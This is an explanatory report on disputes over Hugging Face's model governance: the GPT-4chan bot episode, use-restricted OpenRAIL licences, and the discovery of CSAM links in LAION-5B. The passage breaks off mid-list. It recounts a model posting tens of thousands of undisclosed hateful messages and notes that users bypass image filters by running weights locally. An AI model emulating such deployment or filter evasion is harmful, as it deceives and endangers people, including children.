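# Criticisms of how Hugging Face governs open models, and its ethics team's replies

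## Hugging Face, its ethics team and the GPT-4chan dispute of 2022

Hugging Face runs the largest public site for sharing artificial intelligence models. It began in New York in 2016 as a chatbot company and later built a free platform, the Hugging Face Hub, where users upload and download models, datasets and working demos. A typical model on the Hub is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters (the weights), run it and alter it. The company also employs researchers in ethics, policy and law who help write its rules.

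Those rules have drawn criticism from two sides since 2022. Some critics say Hugging Face hosts harmful models and datasets and does too little about them. Others, many of them open-source advocates, object to the use-restricted licences the company has promoted, which they consider neither open nor effective.

### Files and demos

Hugging Face (2026) reported in its survey *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* that the Hub had reached 13 million users in 2025, with over 2 million public models and more than half a million datasets. By July 2026 it held about 2.9 million models and 1.5 million Spaces, demos that let visitors try a model in the browser, often running on Hugging Face's own computers. About half the models have fewer than 200 downloads each, while the 200 most popular account for nearly half of all downloads.

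Hugging Face has much more control over a demo it runs than over a model file it hosts. Someone who downloads a model can run it offline, retrain it or connect it to a bot, and deleting the original from the Hub does not affect the copies. Using a demo takes no programming skill, so it reaches far more people, but Hugging Face can switch it off at any time. Closing a demo therefore stops casual misuse but barely slows someone who can write a little code.

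The platform-regulation scholars Gorwa and Veale (2023) argue in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* that models are also harder to moderate than posts or pictures. A model can hold content that no moderator will find by looking at the file. Researchers have shown, for example, that GPT-J, an open language model, memorised at least 1% of its training data. A model is also a tool, so a moderator has to choose whether to judge it by its maker's intended use, by misuse that has already happened, or by the misuse that its abilities make likely. It is easy to read the maker's description, but tracking misuse outside the platform, or predicting it, takes staff and expertise that a platform may not have.

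### Who the ethics team are, and what they decide

Margaret Mitchell, who had founded Google's Ethical AI team, joined Hugging Face in August 2021, when it had about 60 staff, according to Tech Brew's *AI-ethics pioneer Margaret Mitchell on her five-year plan* (2021). The philosopher Giada Pistilli followed in May 2022 as Principal Ethicist. Yacine Jernite heads the Machine Learning and Society research group. It grew out of BigScience, an open project with more than 1,000 participants that Hugging Face hosted in 2021 and 2022 to study and build a large language model. Irene Solaiman has led the company's global policy work.

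"The ethics team" is shorthand for all these people, who do not form one department. Solaiman's Hugging Face profile shows separate groups for society and ethics, for machine learning and society, and for policy, and Hugging Face describes its policy work as a joint effort of ethics researchers, lawyers and engineers. Most of the best-known members have stayed. The programme of the 2026 RecSys conference on recommender systems lists Mitchell as the company's Chief Ethics Scientist, and Jernite and Solaiman wrote the 2026 survey with their colleagues Avijit Ghosh and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee. Pistilli and the researcher Sasha Luccioni were still there in October 2025, when Jernite, Pistilli and colleagues published a history of the Machine Learning and Society group.

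It is less clear whether the team decides moderation cases or only advises on them. Pistilli did more than advise. Tech Policy Press' *Giada Pistilli* describes her as overseeing the platform's content moderation policy, and she lists herself as lead for both content policy and moderation. But the October 2025 history describes Jernite's group as researchers and advocates and does not mention moderation. Reports about abusive comments go to a "moderation team" whose members the company's documentation does not name, and complaints about its decisions go to a legal address. In the GPT-4chan dispute, the chief executive, Clément Delangue, announced and defended the decisions himself. Ethics staff most likely write much of the policy and take part in individual cases, but they may not have the final say in contentious ones.

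### "Ethical openness"

Solaiman, Pistilli and seven colleagues set out the team's approach in 2023 in Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*. They argue that a model's effects depend on its context, so a host needs several options between unrestricted release and a ban. They say the host should consider where a model came from, how its developers handle it and how people have used it.

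Some of the measures give users information. A model card is a page that states what a model is for, how its developers made it, and its known limits and risks. Mitchell was the lead author of the 2019 paper that proposed the format. A "Not For All Audiences" tag puts a warning in front of violent or sexual material. Other measures restrict use. Gating makes users identify themselves or accept conditions before they can download a model or dataset, and OpenRAIL licences let anyone use and change a model but forbid listed harmful uses. When users flag a model as high risk, the company considers ranking it lower in the Hub's feeds, asking the owner to gate it or make it private, or disabling access.

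Much of this depends on the uploader's cooperation. Flagging a model opens a public discussion on the model's page, where, according to the newsletter, the owner should make reasonable efforts to respond. A user who thinks a model needs the sensitive-content tag proposes it and waits for the owner to accept. Hugging Face's *Moderation* guide still described public reporting of this kind in 2026. The process works much better for honest mistakes than for deliberate provocations, and a public report can also lead other visitors to the reported content.

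Hugging Face's strongest means of control is its content policy, which sets out what the Hub may host. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), the company named consent as a core value and promised to intervene in disputes between users "only when necessary". The policy forbids, among many other things, hate speech, harassment, malware, all sexual content involving minors and sexual content made without the consent of the people it shows. The terms-of-service tracker ConductAtlas recorded that, by May 2026, uploaders also had to reduce in advance the risk that others could use their content to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material.

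Rules this broad can prohibit content that many people would defend. In 2023 Hugging Face took down a voice model that apparently let users make the Chinese leader Xi Jinping sing. Staff cited a clause in the underlying software's licence that prohibited political activity. Gorwa and Veale point out that the model could also have produced satire that is lawful in many countries, and that the company published only a redacted version of the takedown request.

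### How many models document their risks

Most uploaders leave risks and limitations out of the model card, though the ethics team cares about that part most. For *Responsible AI in the OSS*, a study for the AIES conference on AI and ethics, Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2025) started with the 700,072 models on the Hub in June 2024. They excluded gated models and those not ready for use, then scanned the cards of the remaining 456,545 with a tool developed by Hugging Face's own ethics staff. They ignored placeholder text such as "More information needed", which some software inserts automatically. Only 2.2% of the models had documented risks or limitations, and 15.9% had any reported evaluation.

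Among 7,092 models that met strict definitions of open source, the researchers found that the odds of having a risk section were about two and a half times as high when the developer had also reported an evaluation. Hugging Face asked developers to document their models' risks, but it also ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models by test results, where higher-scoring models were less likely to have that documentation. In a subset of 789 models that had competed on the leaderboard, each standard deviation increase in accuracy was associated with 53% lower odds of risk documentation.

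The 2.2% figure gives a model that nobody downloads the same weight as one with millions of users, and the newsletter had promised thorough cards only for the most-downloaded models. The figure therefore measures uploaders' habits and is a poor guide to what a typical user sees. Carelessness alone does not explain those habits. Individuals had contributed about 87% of the models, and in an earlier internal study by Hugging Face, respondents called the risk section the longest and hardest part of the card.

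### GPT-4chan

Hugging Face had neither gating nor a content policy on 3 June 2022, when Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine-learning researcher with a large YouTube following, released a video about a model he called GPT-4chan. Kilcher had further trained GPT-J on three and a half years of posts from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where racist, antisemitic and misogynist posts are routine. He then used bots to post the model's output on the same board without telling its users. Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022) reported his own count of about 15,000 messages from nine bots in 24 hours, more than a tenth of that day's traffic. The total passed 30,000 within days. Kilcher put the model on the Hub with a card that warned of hate speech and advised against deploying it.

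Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a medical doctor and AI safety researcher in Adelaide, raised the alarm the same day in a tweet addressed to Mitchell. The argument soon moved to the model's discussion page, where Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student at the University of Vermont, opened the thread *Decision to Post* as KCramer. She had no objection to training such a model but criticized the 30,000 unfiltered posts. She had also tried the demo four times with harmless tweets as prompts. One reply was a racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory.

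Oakden-Rayner likewise accepted the model's training but objected to its open download. She proposed that Hugging Face copy how medical researchers share sensitive data, by having applicants register, describe their planned research and sign a data-use agreement. Applicants for MIMIC, one of the medical datasets she named, must first pass a course in research ethics.

Kilcher replied that the Hub was only storage space and the wrong place for the debate. Mitchell, posting as "meg", disagreed: "The model is open; so too is the discussion around it." She posted nothing else in the thread, so she did not say there whether the model should stay up.

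Kilcher also challenged Oakden-Rayner to name an actual harm that came from access to this model and that GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words could not have caused. His argument was about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools, and it has some force because GPT-J and the 4chan dataset were already public. Andrey Kurenkov, who reconstructed the affair for the online AI magazine The Gradient, answered that Kilcher had still done several steps of any imitator's work by releasing a model already tuned to produce abuse, along with code for running it on a server. Kilcher pointed out that he had withheld the bot code, and said the model was hard to steer towards a chosen target. Os Keyes, a doctoral researcher at the University of Washington, told Vice that the demand for proof missed the point because the harm was so easy to foresee. Kilcher's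 test is also a problem for hosts, because copies of a model are already circulating by the time anyone can document a harm.

Delangue joined the thread three days after the upload and called the 4chan experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate". He said that, after much internal debate, the company had decided to keep the model, provided that the card and video clearly warned of its problems and the widget that let visitors run it on the page was off. He argued that researchers could learn what a model trained on such data does and how it compares with others, and that the example would draw attention to the risks. He added that it might also help researchers study parts of the web that already end up in the training data of large models.

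One of Delangue's reasons was weaker than it looked. GPT-4chan had beaten GPT-3 and GPT-J on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and Delangue thought this showed the limits of such tests. Kurenkov noted that all three models scored below chance on the multiple-choice version. Training that only made GPT-J forget things and answer more randomly would therefore have raised its score. On the version with written answers, an irrelevant reply can count as truthful.

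Commenters in the thread quickly saw that switching off the widget had removed only the smaller danger. Visitors could use it to generate one message at a time, whereas anyone with the file could automate thousands, as Kilcher had just done. Several asked the company to take the file down until it could restrict access. Hugging Face instead rushed out its unfinished gating feature and applied it to the model, and soon afterwards blocked downloads altogether. It later made the block permanent, explaining, as the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge reported, that it had found no licence or gate that could guarantee research-only use. A gate of the medical kind needs a custodian who reads the applications, but in the Hub's version, as Gorwa and Veale described it a year later, users accept the terms and pass their contact details to the repository's owner, who in this case was Kilcher.

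By then users had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times. One of them had copied the files to GitHub and the Internet Archive and posted the links in the same thread where Hugging Face had announced the gate. The block stopped later visitors from getting the model from the Hub, but it did not affect copies already downloaded or posted elsewhere. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face researcher and co-author of a book on its software, acknowledged on Twitter that Kilcher had contacted the company before the release. "Looking back, we probably should have asked him to delay", he wrote, until stronger guardrails were in place. So Hugging Face could have acted while a delay would still have worked, but it did not because it lacked a rule or a finished tool.

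The company published its first content policy that August, with guidelines for comments and discussions. For models and datasets, it only invited public feedback. Rules covering models followed in June 2023, a year after GPT-4chan.

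## Use-restricted licences and the objections of open-source advocates

While Hugging Face was drafting its first rules for the Hub, some of its staff were helping to write a licence for models. Unlike the content policy, a licence can set terms for how people use a model after they download it, which Hugging Face had been unable to control in the GPT-4chan case.

BigScience wrote the licence for BLOOM, the multilingual language model it released in 2022. *Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Talat and colleagues, 2022) explains how it chose the terms. Three of the paper's five authors worked at Hugging Face: Jernite, Margaret Mitchell and Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, a company lawyer. BigScience wanted outside researchers to be able to examine BLOOM, so it had to make the weights widely available, but its members did not consider every use acceptable. They first discussed a non-commercial licence,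 but dropped the idea because they could not define commercial use and because other features of a use often mattered more to the risk of harm. They decided to forbid particular uses instead, drawing on the model card, participants' views and the draft EU AI Act.

They called the result a Responsible AI License, or RAIL. People kept asking whether BLOOM was open, understandably, since Meta had released its OPT language model under similar terms that allowed only research. *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, a RAIL Initiative post by Muñoz Ferrandis and the AI researcher Danish Contractor, says this confusion led to the prefix "Open" being added to licences that permit free use and redistribution. In August 2022 BigScience published a version for any model, the OpenRAIL-M licence. Stability AI released its image generator Stable Diffusion the same month under an adapted version of the BLOOM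 licence.

### How the licence works

Much of the BigScience (2022) licence resembles a permissive open-source licence. Users receive a perpetual, worldwide, royalty-free right to copy, modify and distribute the model, along with a similar patent licence, and they can build commercial products on it.

An attachment lists thirteen forbidden uses. Users may not, for example, use the model to harass people or provide medical advice, or publish its output without disclosing that a machine generated it. The disclosure rule would have covered Kilcher's bots on 4chan if GPT-J had carried such a licence.

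Anyone who passes on BLOOM, or a model derived from it, must put the same use restrictions into the agreement with the next user. They can set the other terms themselves, so a company can sell an improved version under its own contract. Derived models include retrained copies and new models trained on BLOOM's output to perform similarly. The licensor reserves the right to restrict forbidden uses remotely, though this is hard to do once someone is running the model on their own computer.

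### Whether a licence with forbidden uses can be open

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the most widely used definition of open source, does not accept use-restricted licences. The sixth of its ten criteria rules out discrimination against fields of endeavour, so a licence cannot bar people from using the software for a particular purpose. An analysis in Lawfare found that the list of disallowed uses for Meta's Llama 3.2 model broke this criterion. The OpenRAIL list breaks it in the same way.

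The Initiative published a separate Open Source AI Definition in 2024, partly in response to the spread of use-restricted licences (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*). The definition builds on the four freedoms of the free-software movement, the first being the freedom to run a program for any purpose. It also asks developers to release their training and evaluation code, and their training data where possible. Because OpenRAIL licences restrict use, a model under one fails the definition even if its developer publishes everything. Version 1.0 was still current in December 2026, when the Open Source Initiative's *ATO 2026* (2026) appeared.

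The free-software movement objects on moral grounds as well. The GNU Project's *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them* compares a program to a pen, whose maker should not have the power to control what people write, even if someone uses it to order the torture of a dissident. The Critical Science Reading Group's *Responsible AI licenses (RAIL)* (2025) summarises several practical arguments from Richard Stallman, the movement's founder. He argues that banning illegal uses adds nothing to the law, and that powerful states and businesses will ignore bans on harmful uses that are legal. People also disagree about what is harmful. Stallman, for example, would reject a ban on military use because he condemns wars of aggression but not fighting back.

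In April 2026 the Free Software Foundation, which Stallman also founded, called RAIL licences "nonfree and unethical" in a post that Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* quotes at length. The foundation added that the licences do not require developers to release training data or source code. Users therefore remain dependent on a developer who can claim to be acting responsibly. In January 2025 the foundation had also objected that Meta's Llama 3.1 licence gave licensors powers that belong to elected lawmakers, as Slashdot reported.

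The complaint about training data and source code would also apply to the MIT and Apache licences, which the Open Source Initiative approves even though they do not require anyone to release source code. BigScience had also put BLOOM's code under ordinary open-source terms. The objection about lawmakers is harder to answer, because the thirteen forbidden uses reflect the judgement of one group of researchers.

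The RAIL Initiative acknowledged from the start that its licences do not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of "open source". *From RAIL to Open RAIL* uses that definition as its reference and shows in a table that the licences differ from it by restricting use. The initiative used "Open" to mean that the model is free of charge and that users can relicense it. So the two sides agree that OpenRAIL is not open source, but disagree about whether it should be called "open" and whether the restrictions do enough good to justify the loss of freedom.

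Hugging Face staff have defended use restrictions. *Responsible AI Licenses* (Muñoz Ferrandis, 2023) argues that open-source licences were not designed for models, and that releasing a model under one can amount to telling users "Do whatever you want with it, I don't care?" *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024), which Jernite and Muñoz Ferrandis wrote with ten others, responds to the argument for leaving harmful uses to the law. It argues that legislation is slow and that general rules cannot easily reflect the weaknesses of a particular model. A translation system with a high error rate, for example, may be fine for recreation but dangerous for medical documents. The paper adds that developers who cannot afford custom legal agreements often have to choose between releasing a model without restrictions and not releasing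 it at all.

The translation example is a good argument for restrictions based on a model's known limits, such as the ban on medical advice. It is a much weaker argument for the ban on harassment, which many countries' laws already cover and which people who mean harm are the least likely to obey.

Alek Tarkowski, director of strategy at the Open Future Foundation, a think tank for the open movement, took a position between the two sides. He wrote in *On the emerging landscape of open AI*, an article for the Open Source Initiative's website, that whether RAIL is really open mattered less than whether the movement should revisit its definitions and "embrace responsible licensing as a flavor of open". He had studied how developers of face-recognition systems used openly licensed photographs, and he saw the resulting unethical uses as a side effect of unrestricted sharing. But he asked whether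 giving up the most permissive licences was necessary or worth it, and listed enforcement and the growing number of licences as unsolved problems. He later co-authored the 2024 paper with McDuff and colleagues. The Open Source Initiative did not adopt his suggestion in its AI definition that year.

### Who could sue

In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (2023), the lawyer Kyle Mitchell raised a different problem, which is that it is unclear who can enforce the licence's restrictions. This should worry people who support them. For example, BigScience might release a model, and a second company, OtherCorp, might improve it. If a stranger then used OtherCorp's version to harass someone online, the licence would plainly forbid it, but it is unclear which party could act on the breach.

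OtherCorp is the most obvious candidate to enforce the restrictions. It supplied the model, so it can normally sue the stranger for breach if it put the restrictions into their agreement. It is less clear whether OtherCorp has to sue. Under the licence, distributors must "require" their users to comply, which could mean calling out violators, threatening to sue them or suing them. Kyle Mitchell thought he could argue either side of the question.

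BigScience may have no agreement with the stranger. It might be able to sue for copyright infringement, depending on who owns the rights in the improved model. It is also unclear whether BigScience could sue OtherCorp for doing nothing. The harassment victim has the weakest position because they are not a party to any of the agreements. They would have to persuade a court that the licence was meant to benefit people like them. The Software Freedom Conservancy was testing a similar theory against the television maker Vizio, arguing that people who buy a device can enforce the open-source licence on its software.

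Some of this uncertainty comes from the requirement that distributors see that the restrictions are "included as an enforceable provision by You". The words "by You" could go with "enforceable", which would let the distributor enforce the terms, or with "included", which would leave open who can enforce them. Kyle Mitchell suggested that a stronger licence would clearly bind every user and require downstream developers to enforce the terms. It would also let the original developers step in, require distributors to pass on reports of suspected abuse, and state that victims can sue. Because the licence lacked such terms, he wondered how far the authors wanted to pursue abusers and how far they wanted to express concern.

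Muñoz Ferrandis answered one of these questions in a 2023 column. He wrote that everyone who redistributes the model gains the ability to enforce the licence, but that "enforcement is not a duty". On that reading, OtherCorp may sue the stranger but does not have to. The column is commentary, not part of the licence, and does not settle whether BigScience or the victim could sue. The Q&A he wrote with Contractor likewise left enforcement to the licensor's discretion, and carried a disclaimer that it was not legal advice.

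Users can also find it hard to tell what a licence forbids. BigScience's ban on medical advice, for example, has no exception for supervision by a doctor. The Q&A advises anyone whose harmless use falls under a ban to ask the licensor for permission, which could become laborious when a model has passed through several developers.

McDuff and colleagues responded in 2024 by standardising the clauses. They compared seven licences and found 22 kinds of restriction, many of which overlapped but differed in scope. They proposed a common core with optional additions for fields such as medicine, and an online tool to assemble the text. The tool went live in March 2024 with ten mandatory clauses and fifteen optional ones, and users had generated 308 licences with it by May 2025. Shared wording makes it easier to see what a licence forbids, but it does not settle who can sue over a breach.

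### Enforcement and compliance

McDuff and colleagues, who support the licences, wrote that no court had tested clauses of this kind by May 2025, and described the tools for tracking compliance as "severely lacking". A scanner can detect that a program uses a particular model, but may not detect whether someone is using that program to deceive or harass people. Large companies might be able to monitor this, but the university groups and small developers who made up many of the licence tool's users may not.

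Hugging Face's takedown of the Xi Jinping voice model over a ban on political activity is one of the few known cases of someone acting on a use restriction. It involved no lawsuit, and free-software advocates could fairly cite it as an example of what they fear.

There is more evidence on whether the restrictions stay attached as people build on a model. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) selected 9,112 popular models on the Hub and searched the code-sharing site GitHub for Python programs that use them. They confirmed active use in about 136,000 software projects, then compared each project's licence with those of its models. By their rules, the project broke the model's licence in 35.5% of 362,424 pairings of a model with a project. In 85% of these violations, the model had a licence written for machine learning and the project had a permissive one. Only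 0.4% of projects kept the terms of such a machine-learning licence.

These figures probably overstate the number of legal breaches. Jewitt and colleagues assumed that an application must include the model's original terms even when its own code has a different licence. But a program can load a model from the Hub by name without containing a copy of it, and the program's permissive licence may cover only its own code. BigScience's licence requires distributors to include the restrictions in agreements about the model and its derivatives, but exempts the accompanying source code. When Jewitt and colleagues applied the European Commission's licence-compatibility rules, which do not cover machine-learning licences well, they found a violation rate of 3.2%. The true rate is uncertain, but the study does show that someone who reads only the application's licence will almost never learn that the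 model has forbidden uses.

Derived models provide a more direct test, because the duty to pass on the list of use restrictions clearly applies to them. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced families of models and found that licences tend to change from restrictive to permissive as developers build on one another's work. OpenRAIL licences were among those developers tended to replace. Developers may choose a new licence for a derived model, but standard MIT and Apache licences do not contain the list. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) therefore treats a switch from a RAIL to a non-RAIL licence as an incompatibility.

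Neither study measured how often people use models in forbidden ways, so they cannot rule out a deterrent effect. Muñoz Ferrandis and Contractor argued that the restrictions deter misuse even when nobody enforces them, because a licensor always could, but conceded that this might not be enough for openly released models. Kyle Mitchell agreed that a credible legal threat can deter people who read the terms and whom the licensor can find. Companies with lawyers are much more likely to meet both conditions than anonymous harassers are.

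In 2023, Muñoz Ferrandis expected the restrictions to pass from user to user until they became an established norm in the AI community, much as developers understand and respect the terms of familiar open-source licences. The evidence so far is against him, since the restrictions are unlikely to become a norm this way if developers drop the text that contains them.

### Adoption

OpenRAIL licences spread quickly at first. Open Future's *The Growth of responsible AI licensing* (2023) found that their share of licensed repositories on the Hub rose from 0.5% to 7% between September 2022 and January 2023. By January 2024, McDuff and colleagues counted 41,700 models with RAIL licences, or 24.0% of the 174,163 that had any licence. Stable Diffusion was a major reason for the growth, and text-to-image models were the most common type with a RAIL licence. But RAIL ranked only fourth by downloads,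 behind the Apache, MIT and Creative Commons licences.

McDuff and colleagues' 2025 paper, which again counted only licensed models, put the RAIL share at 12.1% of almost 650,000. That was about half the earlier 24.0%, although the number of models with these licences had nearly doubled since January 2024. In June 2025, the Critical Science Reading Group found OpenRAIL licences on 77,022 of the 1,785,408 models on the Hub, or 4.3%, against about 400,000 with one of three common open licences. This percentage is not comparable with the other two because the total includes the many models with no licence.

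Use restrictions remain fairly common among popular models, partly because large companies write their own. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 61.4% of the top 500 models had permissive licences. Another 17.8% had custom licences with use policies, such as the Llama, DeepSeek and RAIL licences, and 3.4% were Google Gemma models with a separate use policy.

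Hugging Face used OpenRAIL again for StarCoder, a code-writing model from its BigCode project with the software company ServiceNow. Other developers have changed their minds, sometimes more than once. DeepSeek restricted the uses of its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence. Stable Diffusion went from a use-restricted licence to an open-source one and back. The Allen Institute for AI dropped the use restrictions on its Dolma training dataset, which allowed it to release OLMo, the language models trained on that data, under the Apache licence.

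## The LAION-5B findings and the argument over open release, 2023 to 2024

In December 2023 a Stanford researcher showed that LAION-5B, a dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, contained links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). This was the most serious accusation that open AI models had yet faced. Stable Diffusion had done much to spread OpenRAIL licences, and anyone could download LAION-5B from Hugging Face.

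LAION-5B is a list of 5.85 billion entries that LAION, a German non-profit, compiled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. According to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023), each entry gives an image's web address, its caption and language, and an automatic estimate of whether it is unsafe. To train a model, a developer downloads the list and runs a program that fetches the images from those addresses. Hugging Face was therefore distributing the addresses of illegal pictures rather than the pictures, but a developer who used the list as intended would end up with copies of them.

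### An early warning on the Hub

404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) reported that in August 2022 a user flagged a LAION-5B entry on the Hub whose text seemed to relate to paedophilia. One of the dataset's engineers replied in March 2023 that the link was dead, but that LAION had deleted the entry anyway because of its caption. Alex Champandard, an AI researcher who noticed the exchange, called the seven-month delay "highly questionable".

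After Champandard tweeted about the problem, Margaret Mitchell wrote on Mastodon that people had spent a lot of time and energy looking for CSAM and that "none has been found". She also objected to the abuse some of her colleagues were receiving. The failed search was weak evidence that there was none, because US law does not let most institutions view such images to check them. In 2021, LAION's lead engineer, Richard Vencu, told a researcher that the group had tried to remove links to such images but could not guarantee that it had caught them all.

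### How the Stanford study worked

Champandard took the concern to David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, who began work on it in September 2023. Thiel relied mainly on hashes in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023). A hash is a fingerprint calculated from a file. Child-protection organisations keep the hashes of known abuse images so that others can recognise copies without looking at them. A cryptographic hash matches only an identical file, while a perceptual hash also matches a copy with minor changes.

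Thiel described the procedure to Justin Hendrix in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023). He started with the entries that LAION's software had rated most likely to be unsafe and sent their URLs to PhotoDNA, Microsoft's perceptual-hashing service. The service fetched each image and compared it with known CSAM, so the Stanford team neither downloaded nor viewed the images. Thiel passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff could legally view them and discard any false matches.

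He then used the confirmed images to find more. LAION-5B included numerical representations of its images, so he could search for entries with similar subject matter and run those through PhotoDNA too. In one segment of the dataset, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*, he started with 27 matches and found 2,773 further candidates, of which 1,954 were still online. PhotoDNA matched 88 of those, but they included only 43 different images, some of which appeared up to eight times.

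PhotoDNA recognises only images that someone has already catalogued. To look for new ones, Thiel ran other candidates through a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, and sent the highest-scoring results to the Canadian centre. He also compared exact hashes in the dataset with a database from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In all, he examined more than 32 million entries and identified 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, of which outside experts validated 1,008.

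### Two estimates of the total

Thiel said his count was significantly too low. The hash databases were incomplete, LAION's safety ratings were not fully accurate, and about 30% of the links he checked were dead, although the images might have been online when developers trained their models. He told Hendrix his gut feeling was that the true number was two to five times what he had found.

LAION (2024) disputed the higher estimates. It compared the dataset with more than 16 million hashes from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, as well as hashes from Thiel. It found 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008 from his report, and called this total a "strict upper bound" because many of the links were probably dead.

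LAION's method had one advantage over Thiel's. LAION had calculated hashes for the images in early 2023, so it could identify some whose links had since died. But the hashes were exact, so they would have missed altered copies, and matching against lists of known images could not find unknown ones. The figure of 2,236 is therefore an upper limit only for material that the partner organisations had already catalogued. Thiel's figure is still a valid minimum, but nobody has established the total.

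### What the findings say about the models

Even 3,226 entries amount to only about one in 1.8 million, and Thiel did not test how they had affected any model. He wrote that their presence did not necessarily have a drastic influence, because a generator can combine what it has learned about sexual activity with what it has learned about children, but he thought they probably had some. Duplicates particularly worried him because a model is more likely to produce pictures resembling images repeated in its training data, and the repeated images here showed real victims.

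It is also uncertain which of the images each model was trained on. Stability AI said it had trained its models on a filtered part of LAION-5B and pointed out that another start-up, Runway, had released Stable Diffusion 1.5, the version of most concern. Thiel told Hendrix that the first models were trained on a broad selection that included both explicit images and pictures of children. That combination may have mattered more than the abuse images. CISPA's *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* describes a 2026 study in which even filtering images of children out of the training data was only a partial safeguard.

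Jones (2023) noted in *A widely used AI image training database contained explicit pictures of children* that Thiel had scanned no other datasets, so the study did not show that LAION-5B was worse than others. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection later found abuse images in another AI dataset, which had been available on Academic Torrents since June 2019.

### What the hosts did

Thiel wanted hosts to stop offering LAION-5B and to stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures. In his report, he also called on Hugging Face to introduce better ways to report and remove links to abuse material, according to O'Brien and Hadero (2023) in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*.

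When 404 Media asked Hugging Face whether it would have acted against datasets with links to CSAM if LAION had not removed them first, an unnamed spokesperson answered "Yes." The spokesperson added that the Hub scanned uploads and acted on user reports, that uploaders were responsible for their content, and that LAION-5B was harder to handle because it contained links to other sites.

The point about links has some merit. At PhotoDNA's default limit of about five requests a second, checking every address in LAION-5B would have taken some 37 years. But Thiel got results in about three months by starting with the entries that LAION itself had rated as risky. Hugging Face could have tried the same approach after the 2022 report, and LAION could have tried it before releasing the dataset. Thiel believed that LAION could have filtered out every known abuse image with a child-safety organisation's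 help.

LAION took the dataset down from its site and from the Hub on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published, so Hugging Face never had to act on its "Yes". LAION complained that it had learned of the findings from Bloomberg, although Stanford had known about the links for weeks or months. Thiel confirmed he had not contacted LAION first. The complaint is reasonable, since security researchers usually give those responsible time to fix a problem before publicising it.

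If LAION had deleted only the illegal links, anyone with the old list could have compared it with the new one and obtained a catalogue of abuse images. LAION therefore also removed tens of millions of other entries that its filters flagged as suspicious or explicit, so that a comparison would not single out the illegal ones. It released the result, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024 in two versions, the stricter of which left out about 176 million of the original entries. Both were on the Hub, where users had to give their affiliation and agree to conditions before getting access.

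Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed on the Hub for eight months after the Stanford report. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reported that it was downloaded over 6 million times in one month, more than any other image generator on the platform. When the magazine asked why Hugging Face still hosted the model, spokesperson Brigitte Tousignant did not answer directly, but said that the company did not tolerate CSAM and encouraged people to use Safe Stable Diffusion, a version that suppresses inappropriate images. After the model disappeared from the Hub, Tousignant said Hugging Face had not removed it and referred the magazine to Runway, which did not respond.

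Hundreds of derived models remained on Civitai, another sharing site. That November, a case study by Thorn for the Partnership on AI (2024) found that models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were still the most popular way to generate CSAM in dark-web communities devoted to child abuse. Rebecca Portnoff, Thorn's head of data science, had suggested that companies track misused models by hash, as they already do with images. Hugging Face has used a simple hash to check whether two models are the same, but that check would miss a model retrained even slightly.

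### The case against open release

Safety advocates saw the episode as an example of a general problem with publishing weights. Many people already had the older Stable Diffusion model on their own machines, and Lloyd Richardson, the Canadian centre's director of information technology, said of it, "We can't take that back." As with GPT-4chan, removing the original would not affect those copies. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) adds that people can easily pass on weights without leaving a trace.

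Safeguards are also much easier to maintain on a company's own servers. Stability AI filtered both the requests and the images on its hosted service, but a user who runs the weights at home can avoid those filters. Schneider and Hagendorff (2024) tested ten popular Stable Diffusion models and found that none refused harmful requests or had any other safety measure. Thiel described communities that kept training such models, mostly to make them better at generating explicit content. He added that closed services were easier to patch than "just handing out a raw model to the world".

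Some of the harm was already visible. The IEEE Spectrum article cited an Internet Watch Foundation study of more than 11,000 AI-generated images that users of one dark-web forum had posted in a month. The foundation judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal. Thiel knew of at least five recent cases in which people had made explicit images of schoolchildren, apparently with models derived from Stable Diffusion. But at the end of 2023, Portnoff told the Associated Press that AI-generated images were still a small, though growing, part of what abusers shared.

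### The ethics team's answer

Irene Solaiman had conceded much of this before the Stanford report appeared. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, wrote that misuse of downloadable models is difficult to track, that users can more easily disable their safety controls, and that licences are hard to enforce on them. Her disagreement with the critics was about treating release as a choice between open and closed. She set out six levels:

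- **Fully closed:** nobody outside the developer can use the system.
- **Gradual or staged:** the developer releases it in steps, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 over nine months in 2019.
- **Hosted:** people use it through a simple interface on the developer's servers.
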